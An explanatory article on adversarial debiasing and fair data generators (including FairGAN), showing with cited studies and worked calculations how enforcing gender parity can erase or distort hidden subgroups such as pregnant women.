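# Subgroup unfairness under adversarial debiasing: how removing a protected attribute can harm hidden subgroups

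## How does adversarial debiasing work?

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model to make decisions that do not depend on a personal characteristic such as gender or race. Two models are trained together. The first learns a task, such as predicting who will repay a loan. The second, called the adversary, learns to predict each person's gender or race from the first model's output. Training penalizes the first model when the adversary predicts accurately. If training succeeds, the adversary's predictions are no more accurate than guesses based only on each group's share of the data. Computer scientists developed the method between 2015 and 2018, and medical researchers, among others, still use it.

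A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Deleting it from the data before training fails to protect it, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute to redundant encodings, meaning other features that reveal the attribute. If the column for sex is deleted from a census table, for example, the column for family relationship still contains "wife" and "husband". Most cases are less obvious, but a postcode carries some information about ethnicity, a job title carries some about gender, and a model that combines a hundred such features can often reconstruct the missing column. An adversary addresses this problem by trying to predict the attribute from the model's output, regardless of which features carried the information.

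### Two measures of fairness

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on the measure. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, so a model that approves 30% of men must also approve 30% of women. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people for whom the outcome actually holds, the model must give a positive prediction to the same share of each group, and the same applies among people for whom it does not hold.

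In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a model to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on 16,281 people. The table calculates both measures from their counts. The columns for women and men show results for the model trained without an adversary, and the last column shows the gap that remained after training with one.

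| | Women | Men | Gap | Gap after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who really earn over $50,000 | 590 of 5,421 = 10.9% | 3,256 of 10,860 = 30.0% | 19.1 points | 19.1 points |
| Positive predictions (demographic parity) | 445 of 5,421 = 8.2% | 2,759 of 10,860 = 25.4% | 17.2 points | 10.0 points |
| True positive rate (equalized odds) | 325 of 590 = 55.1% | 2,062 of 3,256 = 63.3% | 8.2 points | 1.1 points |
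| False positive rate (equalized odds) | 120 of 4,831 = 2.5% | 697 of 7,604 = 9.2% | 6.7 points | 0.5 points |

The ordinary model fails both tests, but the two failures need different fixes. Even a model that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity here by 19.1 points, because the base rates of the two sexes differ by that much, though it would satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity. They add that a lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will, because the lender has little data on the smaller group. When base rates differ, a useful model generally can't satisfy both measures, so anyone who sets up an adversary must first decide which one it should enforce.

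### The training loop

Zhang and colleagues call the model that does the task the predictor. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step runs as follows.

1. The predictor takes a batch of records and gives, for each person, a probability that he or she earns more than $50,000.
2. The adversary takes that probability, and nothing else about the person, and gives a guess at the person's sex.
3. The adversary adjusts its internal weights so as to guess a little better next time.
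4. The predictor adjusts its own weights so as to predict income a little better and, at the same time, to make the adversary guess a little worse.

The adversary receives the probability and not the final yes or no, because the fourth step needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the predictor's weights change. Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fairness Road*, write the whole contest as a single objective:

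task loss − λ × adversary loss

A loss is a measure of error, so the predictor minimizes this quantity by keeping its own errors low and the adversary's high, while the adversary is trained to reduce its own errors. The number λ sets how much weight the adversary's errors get. When λ is zero, the adversary has no influence and the predictor trains as usual. As λ grows, the predictor gives up more accuracy to increase the adversary's errors. At the extreme, it returns the same probability for everybody, which gives the adversary no information about the protected attribute but makes the predictions useless.

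The rule that Zhang and colleagues use has one more part. The change in weights that would most improve the income predictions may also make the adversary's guesses better or worse. They remove the component of the change that affects those guesses before adding the push against the adversary. Otherwise, the component could outweigh the push, and the predictor would change in a direction that helps the adversary.

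The same paper illustrates this with a toy problem. Each person is randomly assigned to group 0 or group 1, and a hidden quantity averages one unit higher in group 1. The predictor sees the group, *r*, and a noisy reading of the hidden quantity, *u*, while the outcome depends on a separate noisy reading. Ordinary training produces a score of roughly 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*, which directly rewards membership in group 1. Deleting *r* would not remove the group's influence, because *u* also averages higher in group 1. Adversarial training produces roughly 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6. The negative weight on *r* offsets the higher average of *u* in group 1, so the debiased model still uses the protected attribute, but does so to cancel the attribute's influence.

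So far the adversary enforces demographic parity, because any difference between the predictions for men and women helps it guess a person's sex. To enforce equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary each person's true outcome. The adversary's loss is usually cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer. In the census test data, an adversary given only the proportions of men and women can reduce its loss to about 0.636. One that is also given whether each person really earns over $50,000 can reach about 0.611, since most high earners are men. The predictor can't remove that advantage, so it isn't penalized for it. It is penalized only if the adversary improves further by using the predictions, which is possible only if men and women with the same true income get systematically different predictions.

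In the census experiment, adversarial debiasing reduced the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates to about one percentage point or less, while overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. Very little of this change came from finding high-earning women whom the old model had missed, as the number recognised rose only from 325 to 327. The number of women wrongly placed in the high bracket rose from 120 to 313, and the number of high-earning men recognised fell from 2,062 to 1,840.

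When Zhang and colleagues trained a model for equalized odds, early runs got stuck near demographic parity, and they had to increase the weight on the adversary steadily during training. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

### From censored to transferable representations

The census predictor was a simple formula with a single output. A neural network converts its input (data about a person, an image or a text) into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. An adversary can take this representation as input instead of the final prediction, and this version of the method came first.

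Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the use of adversaries back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 used one to make the parts of a representation independent of one another. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made the technique famous with networks that learn to produce realistic images by fooling a second network. Edwards and Storkey modeled their method most directly on work by Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues, who wanted a network trained on one kind of data to work on another. Ganin and colleagues trained the network until an adversary could not predict from the representation which kind of data it came from. Edwards and Storkey used the same approach with data about men and data about women as the two kinds.

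Edwards and Storkey's system has four networks. An encoder turns the record into a representation, a predictor uses it to do the task, an adversary tries to guess the protected attribute from it, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original record from it. Without the predictor and decoder, the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same representation. Training can also fail if the encoder and adversary are badly matched. The encoder gets almost no signal about how to improve when the adversary is far ahead, and a very weak adversary pushes it in arbitrary directions. In some runs, Edwards and Storkey therefore paused whichever side was too far ahead.

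Madras, Creager and colleagues, working at the same time as Zhang and colleagues, gave a reason in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) for applying the adversary to the representation rather than the output. They imagine a data owner who sells representations to firms without knowing how the firms will use them. The owner wants any classifier built on these representations to be fair, even if the firm building it is trying to discriminate.

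Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the representation. Suppose one such classifier approves 30% of men and 20% of women. An adversary could copy it, guessing "man" for everyone it approves and "woman" for everyone else. It would be right about 30% of the men and 80% of the women. Madras and colleagues score an adversary by adding these two shares and subtracting one, which gives 0.10, exactly the gap in approvals. The best possible adversary scores at least this high, so the classifier's gap can't exceed that adversary's score. A similar argument covers equalized odds. Scoring each group separately also keeps a large group from outweighing a small one, which they show can happen with cross-entropy.

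They tested the idea on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the encoder, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its representations to predict ten kinds of medical claim that had not been used to train the encoder. On seven of the ten, their method gave the smallest equalized-odds gap of the five compared. An adversary given only the predictor's output and the true outcome, as in the design of Zhang and colleagues, did no better on average than a plain penalty on the gap. Using the encoder's representations, a separate network could still distinguish older from younger patients with 76% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

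### Attribute removal in 2025 and 2026

Both designs are still in use, though the adversary now more often reads a representation. Several recent systems replace the alternating steps with gradient reversal, a technique introduced by Ganin. A connecting layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the correction that comes back, so a single training step both improves the adversary and trains the rest of the model against it. *Stride-Net* (2026) uses this technique to diagnose chest X-rays. *FairEnc* (2026), a system for detecting glaucoma, uses adversaries for several protected attributes together, and *FairITR* (2026) applies an adversary to rules that choose a treatment for each patient. Some generators, which are models that produce synthetic data resembling real data, also train against this kind of adversary.

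A newer use of adversarial debiasing is to alter representations that somebody else's model has produced. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, took lists of 1,408 numbers that a large pretrained model computes from lung scans, and trained a small network to rewrite them so that adversaries would predict age and sex less accurately. Before the rewriting, a linear classifier predicted the patient's sex with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Afterwards it scored 0.669. The rewritten representations were about as useful as the originals for predicting lung cancer. Some information about sex remained, although Zheng and colleagues speak of eliminating demographic information. They tested only linear models, and a more flexible classifier might recover more.

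Other researchers pursue the same aim without an adversary, in a field called concept erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that flattens the representation along the directions that separate the groups and preserves the rest of its geometry. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and plot how much usefulness is lost as protection increases. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, also use a projection. They state the objection to adversaries most directly, arguing that if "debiased" means that a chosen adversary fails, then what has been removed from the representation depends on the choice of adversary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) similarly questions whether existing nonlinear methods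 remove an attribute or only make it harder to recover.

### What the adversary's failure proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that if an ideal adversary's loss is no lower than it would be from knowing only the proportion of each sex, the predictions are statistically independent of sex, which is demographic parity. If the predictions did depend on sex, knowing a person's prediction would make that person's sex less uncertain, and an ideal adversary would use this to lower its loss. If the adversary also has the true outcome and the prediction still does not lower its loss, the predictions are independent of sex among people with the same outcome, which is equalized odds. When the adversary reads the representation, the conclusion extends to everything computed from the representation alone.

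Real adversaries fall short of the ideal. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) trained eight kinds of supposedly fair representation on six datasets, then used an automated search to find the best classifier for recovering the protected attribute from each. For gradient reversal and the other deterministic methods that do not coarsely round their representations, the classifiers recovered the attribute well above chance at many or all settings of the trade-off, even where the decisions looked fair, as with one set of records on criminal defendants. Part of the reason is mathematical, since a network whose layers never map two different inputs to the same output cannot lose information. The theorem does not apply to common designs, but in a follow-up test one of these did not reliably remove the attribute either. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic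 Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that none of the methods tested made the representation exactly independent of the attribute. An adversary that performs at chance at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of independence unless newly trained classifiers also fail to recover the attribute.

Even if an ideal adversary cannot identify the group, the model may not work equally well for both groups. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited models that estimate what a student has learned, and measured the gap between groups in how well the models predicted whether a student would answer correctly. At full strength, their adversary identified the group no better than chance. Yet debiasing left the gap essentially unchanged in every configuration that kept the model accurate. Their adversary was trained together with the model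 and may have missed something. But even a perfect adversary would test only whether the representation is independent of the group, and an independent representation can still support better predictions for one group than for the other.

Independence also doesn't determine how the model treats people within each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which predates the use of adversaries for fairness by years, explains that parity for a group does not imply parity for its parts. One of its examples is an employer who interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but takes little care to invite the strongest. In the census experiment, equalized odds held almost exactly, and the number of women whom the model wrongly placed in the high bracket rose by 193. The adversary could not detect whether these were women of all kinds or mostly, say, married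 women over fifty.

A subgroup is part of a protected group, such as pregnant women among women. An intersectional subgroup, such as Black women, is defined by two or more protected attributes together. Many subgroups are hidden, meaning that the data have no label for them or the developers do not check them. Suppose that a hiring model invites 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women to an interview, and that ten of the women are pregnant. The model may have invited five of the ten or none. Either way, it invites half of each sex, so demographic parity holds and an adversary that sees only the invitations cannot predict sex better than chance. Giving the adversary the true outcome as well does not solve the problem, because the model can still invite equal shares of qualified men and qualified women while rejecting every qualified pregnant woman.

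One of two risks for the pregnant women is that the model can erase information about their pregnancy. Pregnancy predicts sex almost without error, so a strong adversary will detect sex from any representation that includes it. The model can defeat that adversary only by hiding pregnancy, along with whatever pregnancy means for the task. Parikh and colleagues argue that this risk is general, because when features that matter for a prediction also differ between groups, removing every trace of the group removes some of those features.

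The adversary may also overlook small subgroups. Its loss is an average over everyone in the data, so a subgroup that makes up one per cent of the data contributes about one per cent of that average, however badly the model treats it. Grari and colleagues saw this happen with the method of Zhang and colleagues. They used it to train models for demographic parity between men and women on census records, and between racial groups on records of criminal defendants, then measured the gaps within separate age bands. Most gaps had narrowed, but some stayed large, especially in bands with few people.

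## Can a data generator satisfy the adversary by leaving a subgroup out?

The example of the pregnant women comes from Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), who suggest in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* that if a generator is trained to hide gender, the women it produces may mostly be women who are not pregnant. Unfairness would then shift from a gap between men and women to a gap between pregnant women and others. This is a conjecture in the paper's discussion, and its experiments don't test it. Leaving pregnancy out would satisfy the adversary, but whether the generator learns to do so depends on what else it is trained to achieve.

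Leaving out a subgroup would matter because people use synthetic data in place of real data. A hospital that cannot release its patients' records may release synthetic ones, and a researcher with too few examples of a disease may generate more. If the synthetic data included no pregnant patients, a diagnostic model trained on it would learn nothing about them.

### Why generators miss rare groups

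A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a synthetic record or image. The discriminator receives real and synthetic examples and learns to estimate how likely each one is to be real, while the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. With unlimited data, computing time and network capacity, the synthetic examples would have the same distribution as the real ones after training.

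In practice many GANs produce only some of the kinds of example in their training data, a failure called mode collapse. Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, measured it on images of three stacked digits, which come in 1,000 equally common combinations. In 240,000 synthetic images, StyleGAN2, a leading image generator at the time, produced 940 of the combinations, and SNGAN, an older design, produced 571.

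A data generator is most likely to leave out rare kinds of examples. Yu and colleagues explain that training pulls each synthetic image towards some cluster of real ones but does not ensure that every cluster has a synthetic image near it. They trained StyleGAN2 on 30,000 photographs of celebrities and measured its recall, which is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce. Recall was 0.58 for people with eyeglasses (6% of the photographs) and 0.46 for bald people (2%). Recall did not depend only on rarity, since it was 0.74 for people labelled as attractive with high cheekbones and bags under their eyes, who made up about 4% of the photographs. Across 40 attributes, the generator covered groups less well when they were rarer or more varied in appearance.

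In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) found that GANs can produce a much smaller share of female and non-white faces than their training data contain. They trained GANs on 17,245 portraits of engineering professors and asked people to label samples of real and synthetic faces. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the real sample but only 6.7% of the output of DCGAN, a simple and popular design. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.3%. ProGAN, a more advanced design, caused no statistically significant drop in the share of feminine faces, but it reduced the share of non-white faces to 11.3%.

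A GAN can also overproduce one group when neither is rare, as Kenfack and colleagues found in 2021. They inverted the colors of half the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that half had white backgrounds and half black. They trained ten generators and sampled 1,000 digits from each. In most of the ten, one color clearly outnumbered the other, and which color dominated varied from run to run. When the training data were split 70 to 30, most generators produced mainly the majority color. Five generators trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with half the images darkened, also tended to produce mostly one group.

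Their third dataset, CelebA, contains celebrity faces, 61.4% of them female and 38.6% male. The generator produced mostly women and few people with dark skin, and most of the Black faces it did produce were of worse quality. Kenfack and colleagues give no counts for these faces, so this result is weaker evidence than the result for digits.

In a follow-up paper, *RepFair-GAN*, Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the discriminator's gradients, the corrections that determine how far each weight moves. On the half-darkened house numbers, the darkened images came to produce larger gradients during training and ended up as 60% of the output. They proposed feeding the discriminator real images from one group at a time and shrinking any gradient above a set limit. On the digits, this cut the difference between the two groups' shares from about 18% to 3%. The imbalance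 returned when the limit was very high, even though the groups still alternated, which suggests that shrinking the gradients was what reduced it. When the limit was very low, the generator failed to produce realistic digits.

RepFair-GAN needs a group label for every real image and is designed to generate the groups in equal shares, whatever their shares in the population. If the images were labeled by sex, it would balance men and women but could still leave out pregnant women. Labeling them by pregnancy instead would set a target of half of all synthetic people being pregnant.

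### What FairGAN's adversary sees

None of these generators had to hide anyone's sex. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, added that requirement. Their generator receives a person's sex along with the random numbers, and produces the rest of the record, including the outcome, such as whether the person earns over $50,000. It trains against two opponents, which receive different data:

- The discriminator sees complete real and synthetic records, including sex and outcome, and guesses whether each is real.
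- The adversary, which the paper calls the second discriminator, sees only synthetic records with the sex removed, and guesses the sex.

The equations and training procedure in *FairGAN* give the adversary only synthetic records, although *RepFair-GAN* says it also receives real ones. The adversary therefore cannot detect that a subgroup is missing. Only the discriminator can penalize the generator for leaving out pregnant women.

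Xu and colleagues prove that, against ideal opponents, the generator minimizes the following quantity, apart from constants:

JSD(real records, synthetic records) + λ × JSD(synthetic women, synthetic men)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they do not overlap. The first term rewards realism and the second rewards similarity between the sexes. If men and women differ in the real data, the two terms cannot both be zero, and λ sets the weight on similarity.

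They tested the system on 48,842 census records with λ set to 1. The gap between men and women in the share earning over $50,000 fell from 19.9 points in the real data to 4.1 in the synthetic data. When applied to real people, a classifier trained on the synthetic data had a gap of about 4.6 points and an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 17.8 points and 84.7% for one trained on real data. A simple classifier could still guess sex from the other attributes in the synthetic data better than chance. It was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 15% on real data and 50% for pure guessing.

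These census records pose a version of the pregnancy problem, since "wife" and "husband" reveal sex almost perfectly. To make the sexes alike, a generator must produce fewer records labeled "wife", give that label to some men, or do both. Xu and colleagues plot how often each value occurs among synthetic women and men, but they do not discuss how the records labeled "wife" changed.

### Omitting pregnancy, inventing it or mixing the two

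The theorem in *FairGAN* lets us calculate what an ideal generator would do about pregnancy, a case the paper does not consider. Suppose that half the people are women, that 5% of women are pregnant, and that men and women who are not pregnant are otherwise alike. Also suppose that both opponents are ideal and that λ is so large that synthetic men and women must be identical. The generator can then vary only the pregnancy rate *q*, which is the same for both sexes. Setting *q* to 0 omits pregnancy, while setting it to 5% makes the data accurate for women but also makes 5% of the synthetic men pregnant.

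Let *f* be the true rate among women, and let JSD(*p*, *q*) compare a real group in which a share *p* is pregnant with a synthetic group in which a share *q* is. Half the people belong to each sex, so the generator minimizes

J(*q*) = ½ JSD(*f*, *q*) + ½ JSD(0, *q*)

For a yes-or-no attribute, with *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, the divergence is

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ [*p* ln(*p*/*m*) + *q* ln(*q*/*m*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*))]

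Its slope with respect to *q* is

½ [ln(2*q*/(*p* + *q*)) − ln(2(1 − *q*)/(2 − *p* − *q*))]

At the minimum, the slopes for women (*p* = *f*) and men (*p* = 0) add up to zero, which gives

*q*/(*f* + *q*) = (1 − *q*)² / ((2 − *f* − *q*)(2 − *q*))

When pregnancy is rare, *f* and *q* are small and the right-hand side is close to ¼. Then 4*q* ≈ *f* + *q*, so *q* ≈ *f*/3. For *f* = 5%, the exact solution is *q* = 1.69%.

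| Pregnancy rate for both sexes | Effect | J(*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No one is pregnant | 0.0088 |
| 1.7% | Best mix | 0.0052 |
| 2.5% | Total number of pregnancies is correct, but half are men's | 0.0055 |
| 5% | Women are accurate, and as many men are pregnant | 0.0088 |

Leaving pregnant women out entirely is therefore not the best solution for an ideal generator, though it is no worse than copying the women's pregnancy rate to the men. The best mix of the two still removes two thirds of the pregnant women and records 1.7% of men as pregnant. A diagnostic model trained on such data would have few pregnant patients to learn from, and half of them would be men.

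The size of the loss depends on the assumptions. With λ at 1, as in the census experiment, the same method gives a rate of about 2.2% for women and 1.2% for men. If both sexes must have the same rate and women make up only a third of the data, as they do in the census records, the best shared rate falls from a third of the true female rate to about a seventh. It falls because men then count for twice as much as women in the average, and the accurate rate for men is zero.

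The result also depends on whether the discriminator receives sex as an input. Xu and colleagues analyze a simpler variant in which it does not, so it cannot distinguish a pregnant man from a pregnant woman. They prove that the generated data for each sex then follows the average of the real distributions for men and women, which here gives both sexes a pregnancy rate of 2.5%.

The answer also depends on the measure of realism. A generator trained to maximize the probability of the real records would also produce 2.5%. It could never produce zero, because that would give every real pregnant woman a probability of zero. A measure based only on the plausibility of each synthetic record would lead the generator to omit pregnant women entirely, because the real data contain no pregnant men. The Jensen-Shannon divergence falls between these two measures.

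Mode collapse could bring a real generator closer than the ideal one to leaving pregnant people out entirely. The best mix improves on leaving them out by less than 0.004, and a batch of 100 real records contains only two or three pregnant women, so the training signal is weak and noisy. The discriminator can recognize a pregnant man from a single record, but it can detect missing pregnant women only from overall frequencies. Once the generator stops producing pregnant people, it gets no direct feedback on them.

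The order of training may add to this. Xu and colleagues trained the generator for 2,000 passes through the data without the adversary, then another 2,000 with it. If the generator had learned about pregnancy before the adversary was added, nearly all its pregnant people would be women, and the adversary would penalize those records. The generator could respond by making fewer people pregnant, or by ignoring the sex it receives as input, which would produce pregnant men. Counting pregnant women and men in the output before and after adding the adversary could show how the generator responds.

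### Proposed remedies

One of two remedies Kenfack and colleagues proposed in 2021 is to give the generator and discriminator each person's group label, so that a user can request equal numbers of women and men. They warn that "biases may shift to subgroups", since the generator could still produce only women who are not pregnant. FairGAN already receives the label for sex, but the conflict over pregnancy remains.

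Kenfack and colleagues also propose training several generators in sequence. Each new generator is penalized for output close to that of the earlier ones, which should push it towards parts of the data that they missed. When producing data, the system would favor generators whose usual output differs from what it has already produced. This needs no subgroup labels, but a record can differ from earlier output without being realistic. They left the testing to future work.

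Yu and colleagues tested a remedy for missing groups. Their method finds the closest synthetic image for each real image and trains the generator to bring the two closer together, so every real image influences training. Recall for bald people rose from 0.46 to 0.67 without any subgroup labels, and to 0.84 when the matching concentrated on photographs of bald people. A similar loss term in FairGAN would penalize the generator more for leaving out pregnant women. But the generator would still have to make men and women look alike, so it might keep the pregnant women and add pregnant men to match.

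### Subgroup counts in synthetic health data

A generator can under-represent some groups even when it isn't required to hide sex. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, examined published datasets from HealthGAN, a GAN for medical records. They compared the odds of belonging to each subgroup in the synthetic and real data, and classed a subgroup as highly under-represented if its synthetic odds were below 80% of the real ones. In a synthetic version of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston, Black patients and patients who died were highly under-represented, while White and Asian patients were highly over-represented.

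HealthGAN did much better on a survey of how Americans spend their time. The synthetic data kept the shares of men and women, and of each age band, close to the real ones. It had too few women aged 75 and over and too many men aged 25 to 34, but this showed only when sex and age were combined. Even when a group has the right number of people, its records can be inaccurate. The synthetic data reproduced daily changes in sleep much less faithfully for people aged 75 and over than for those aged 15 to 24.

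In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three GANs on MIMIC-III, with subgroups defined by race, age, sex and whether the patient died. They also generated synthetic patients for each combination of race, age and sex that had fewer than 150 real ones, enough to bring it to 150. They discarded those that looked unrealistic and retrained the GAN on the enlarged dataset. The table gives the number of subgroups whose share was badly wrong before and after this step.

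| Generator | Highly under-represented: before | After | Highly over-represented: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 25 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| HealthGAN | 24 | 13 | 26 | 15 |
| CTGAN | 21 | 16 | 32 | 26 |

The generators overrepresented some subgroups and underrepresented others. CTGAN, for example, produced far too many Black men who died. Adding patients helped with all three generators, but many subgroups remained badly misrepresented. The method also requires developers to name the subgroups in advance, and the extra patients come from models trained on the same small number of real patients. Salarian and colleagues have not yet tested whether models trained on the new data make better predictions for the smaller groups.

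Other generators preserve group statistics closely. *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) compared generators that add noise to limit what the data reveal about any individual. One of them, AIM, which is not a GAN, counts how often combinations of attributes occur, adds noise to the counts, and builds synthetic data to match. In AIM's version of the census data, 11.0% of women and 30.3% of men earned over $50,000, almost exactly the shares in the real data. This shows that a generator need not distort large groups, but it is little evidence of whether the generator preserves small groups within them.

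The GANs in the same comparison did much worse, which Pereira and colleagues attribute partly to their need for large amounts of data. One of them, PATE-CTGAN, generated data in which nearly equal shares of women and men were high earners (5.6% and 5.8%). A classifier trained on these data predicted almost no high earners of either sex among real people, so its demographic parity gap was zero. No adversary had enforced parity, but the result shows how omission can produce a perfect fairness score.

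### Diffusion models and recent fair generators

Many newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic example step by step. They are trained to remove noise added to real examples, and the standard design has no discriminator. Each real record contributes directly to the training error, so leaving out pregnant women raises that error, though only slightly if they are rare. Diffusion models can still reproduce the biases of their training data, as *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) points out for models that generate tables.

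Researchers have therefore added fairness requirements to these models too. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* mentions FairTGAN, which adds a fairness penalty to a GAN, and FairTabDDPM, which adds one to a diffusion model. The paper's own diffusion model receives the protected attribute and a rough reconstruction of the record, then refines the reconstruction. Any generator that must produce identical data for men and women, whatever its design, still has to omit pregnancy, invent it or mix the two.

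Synthetic images can reduce gaps between large groups. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* compares diagnostic models trained on real X-rays with models trained on synthetic ones, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model trained on synthetic images had score gaps of 0.014 between racial groups and 0.017 between age groups. For models trained on real images, the gaps ranged from 0.030 to 0.075 by race and from 0.011 to 0.036 by age. Each comparison covers only one attribute, so it could miss a gap affecting older Black women, for example.

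Others use generators to produce more data about scarce groups. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) do this for health records in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, describes CoDSA, a method that directs diffusion models to regions of the data that have few real examples or that the user chooses. A developer who knew that pregnant patients were scarce in the data could use it to generate more examples of them.

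Carelessly adding synthetic records can worsen a model's performance for minority subgroups even when its overall results improve, according to *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (2026), a review of synthetic medical data. One reason, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), is that the added records may be less accurate for minority subgroups than for everyone else. Developers had evaluated fairness for only two of the seven table-generating methods the survey examined, and had not fully evaluated whether any method's output covered the variety in the real data. The survey recommends reporting coverage for each subgroup alongside the usual measures of quality.

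## What does hiding gender from a model do to pregnant women?

A generator can leave pregnant women out of its data, but a predictive model has to make a prediction for every real patient, including them. If an adversary forces such a model to hide gender, the model also has to hide pregnancy, because pregnancy reveals gender. We can calculate how much the model loses with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a hospital has 500 male and 500 female patients, and 25 of the women are pregnant. One of the hospital's drugs is dangerous in pregnancy, and a model should warn the pregnant patients about it. The model uses only each patient's representation to decide whom to warn.

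### The 50% cap

If the representation is independent of gender, each of its values is equally common among men and women. Half the patients with any given value are then men, so at most half can be pregnant. For any value *z*,

P(pregnant | *z*) ≤ P(woman | *z*) = P(woman) = 50%

The cap equals women's share of the patients, so it would be 33% in a hospital where a third of the patients are women. A larger network or more data can't raise it.

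The best representation under this constraint gives the 25 pregnant women the same value as 25 of the men. That value is still very informative, because a patient who has it has a 50% chance of being pregnant, compared with 2.5% for the average patient. A decision rule that also received the patient's sex could distinguish the pregnant women from the men, but its warnings would then reveal gender.

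The model must also turn the representation into a decision. Demographic parity requires it to warn equal numbers of men and women here, because the groups are the same size. Suppose it correctly warns *a* pregnant women and mistakenly warns *b* women who are not pregnant. It must then warn *a* + *b* men, all of them by mistake. The total number of errors is

(25 − *a*) + *b* + (*a* + *b*) = 25 + 2*b*

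The number of pregnant women warned, *a*, cancels out. Warning nobody makes 25 errors, and so does warning all 25 pregnant women along with 25 men. Every mistaken warning to a woman adds two errors, her own and the matching man's. So if imperfect signs of pregnancy lead to any mistaken warnings to women, warning nobody makes fewer errors. A model that warns nobody is also 97.5% accurate, which looks good in a summary of results.

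Whether to warn pregnant women can depend on how many men and women there are. With 1,000 men and 500 women, each warning to a woman requires two to men, so warning nobody is best even when the signs identify pregnancy perfectly. With 250 men and 500 women, warning all the pregnant women requires only 12 or 13 mistaken warnings to men, so the warnings are worth giving.

Missing a pregnancy is much worse than giving a needless warning. Suppose it is nine times as bad. The model should then warn any woman whose chance of being pregnant exceeds 10%. Under the parity requirement, however, each warning to a woman brings a needless one to a man, which raises the threshold to 20%. Women whose chance is between 10% and 20% therefore lose their warning. They may be early in pregnancy, with few signs of it in their records.

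### The bound on the groups' errors

The pregnancy example is a case of a general theorem. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a model satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

error rate of women + error rate of men ≥ |base rate of women − base rate of men|

Each mistake moves a group's number of positive predictions at most one further from its number of actual positives, so the group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its share of positive predictions. Demographic parity gives both groups the same share, *r*. In the hospital, the women's error rate is at least |5% − *r*| and the men's is at least *r*. These add up to at least 5% whatever *r* is, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between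 the base rates, here 2.5%.

The bound allows the errors to fall on either women or men. If the model warns nobody, women have an error rate of 5% and men have none. If it warns the 25 pregnant women and 25 men, the rates are reversed. Both outcomes are equally accurate, but a man can ignore a warning about pregnancy, while a pregnant woman who gets no warning may take the drug. When the model warns nobody, the 5% error rate among women also hides an error rate of 100% among pregnant women.

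When parity is only approximate, the bound falls by the size of the remaining gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates. A perfect model warns 5% of women and no men, so its gap is five percentage points and the bound is zero.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a network to predict income from census records, with an adversary that took its last hidden layer as input. With the adversary's weight at 5, the demographic parity gap between men and women fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, while the sum of the two groups' error rates rose only from 27.5% to 29.5%. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points but caused most of the total rise in error, bringing the sum to 36.0%. The bound did not require any rise, because the ordinary model's error rates already summed to more than the 19.7-point difference in base rates.

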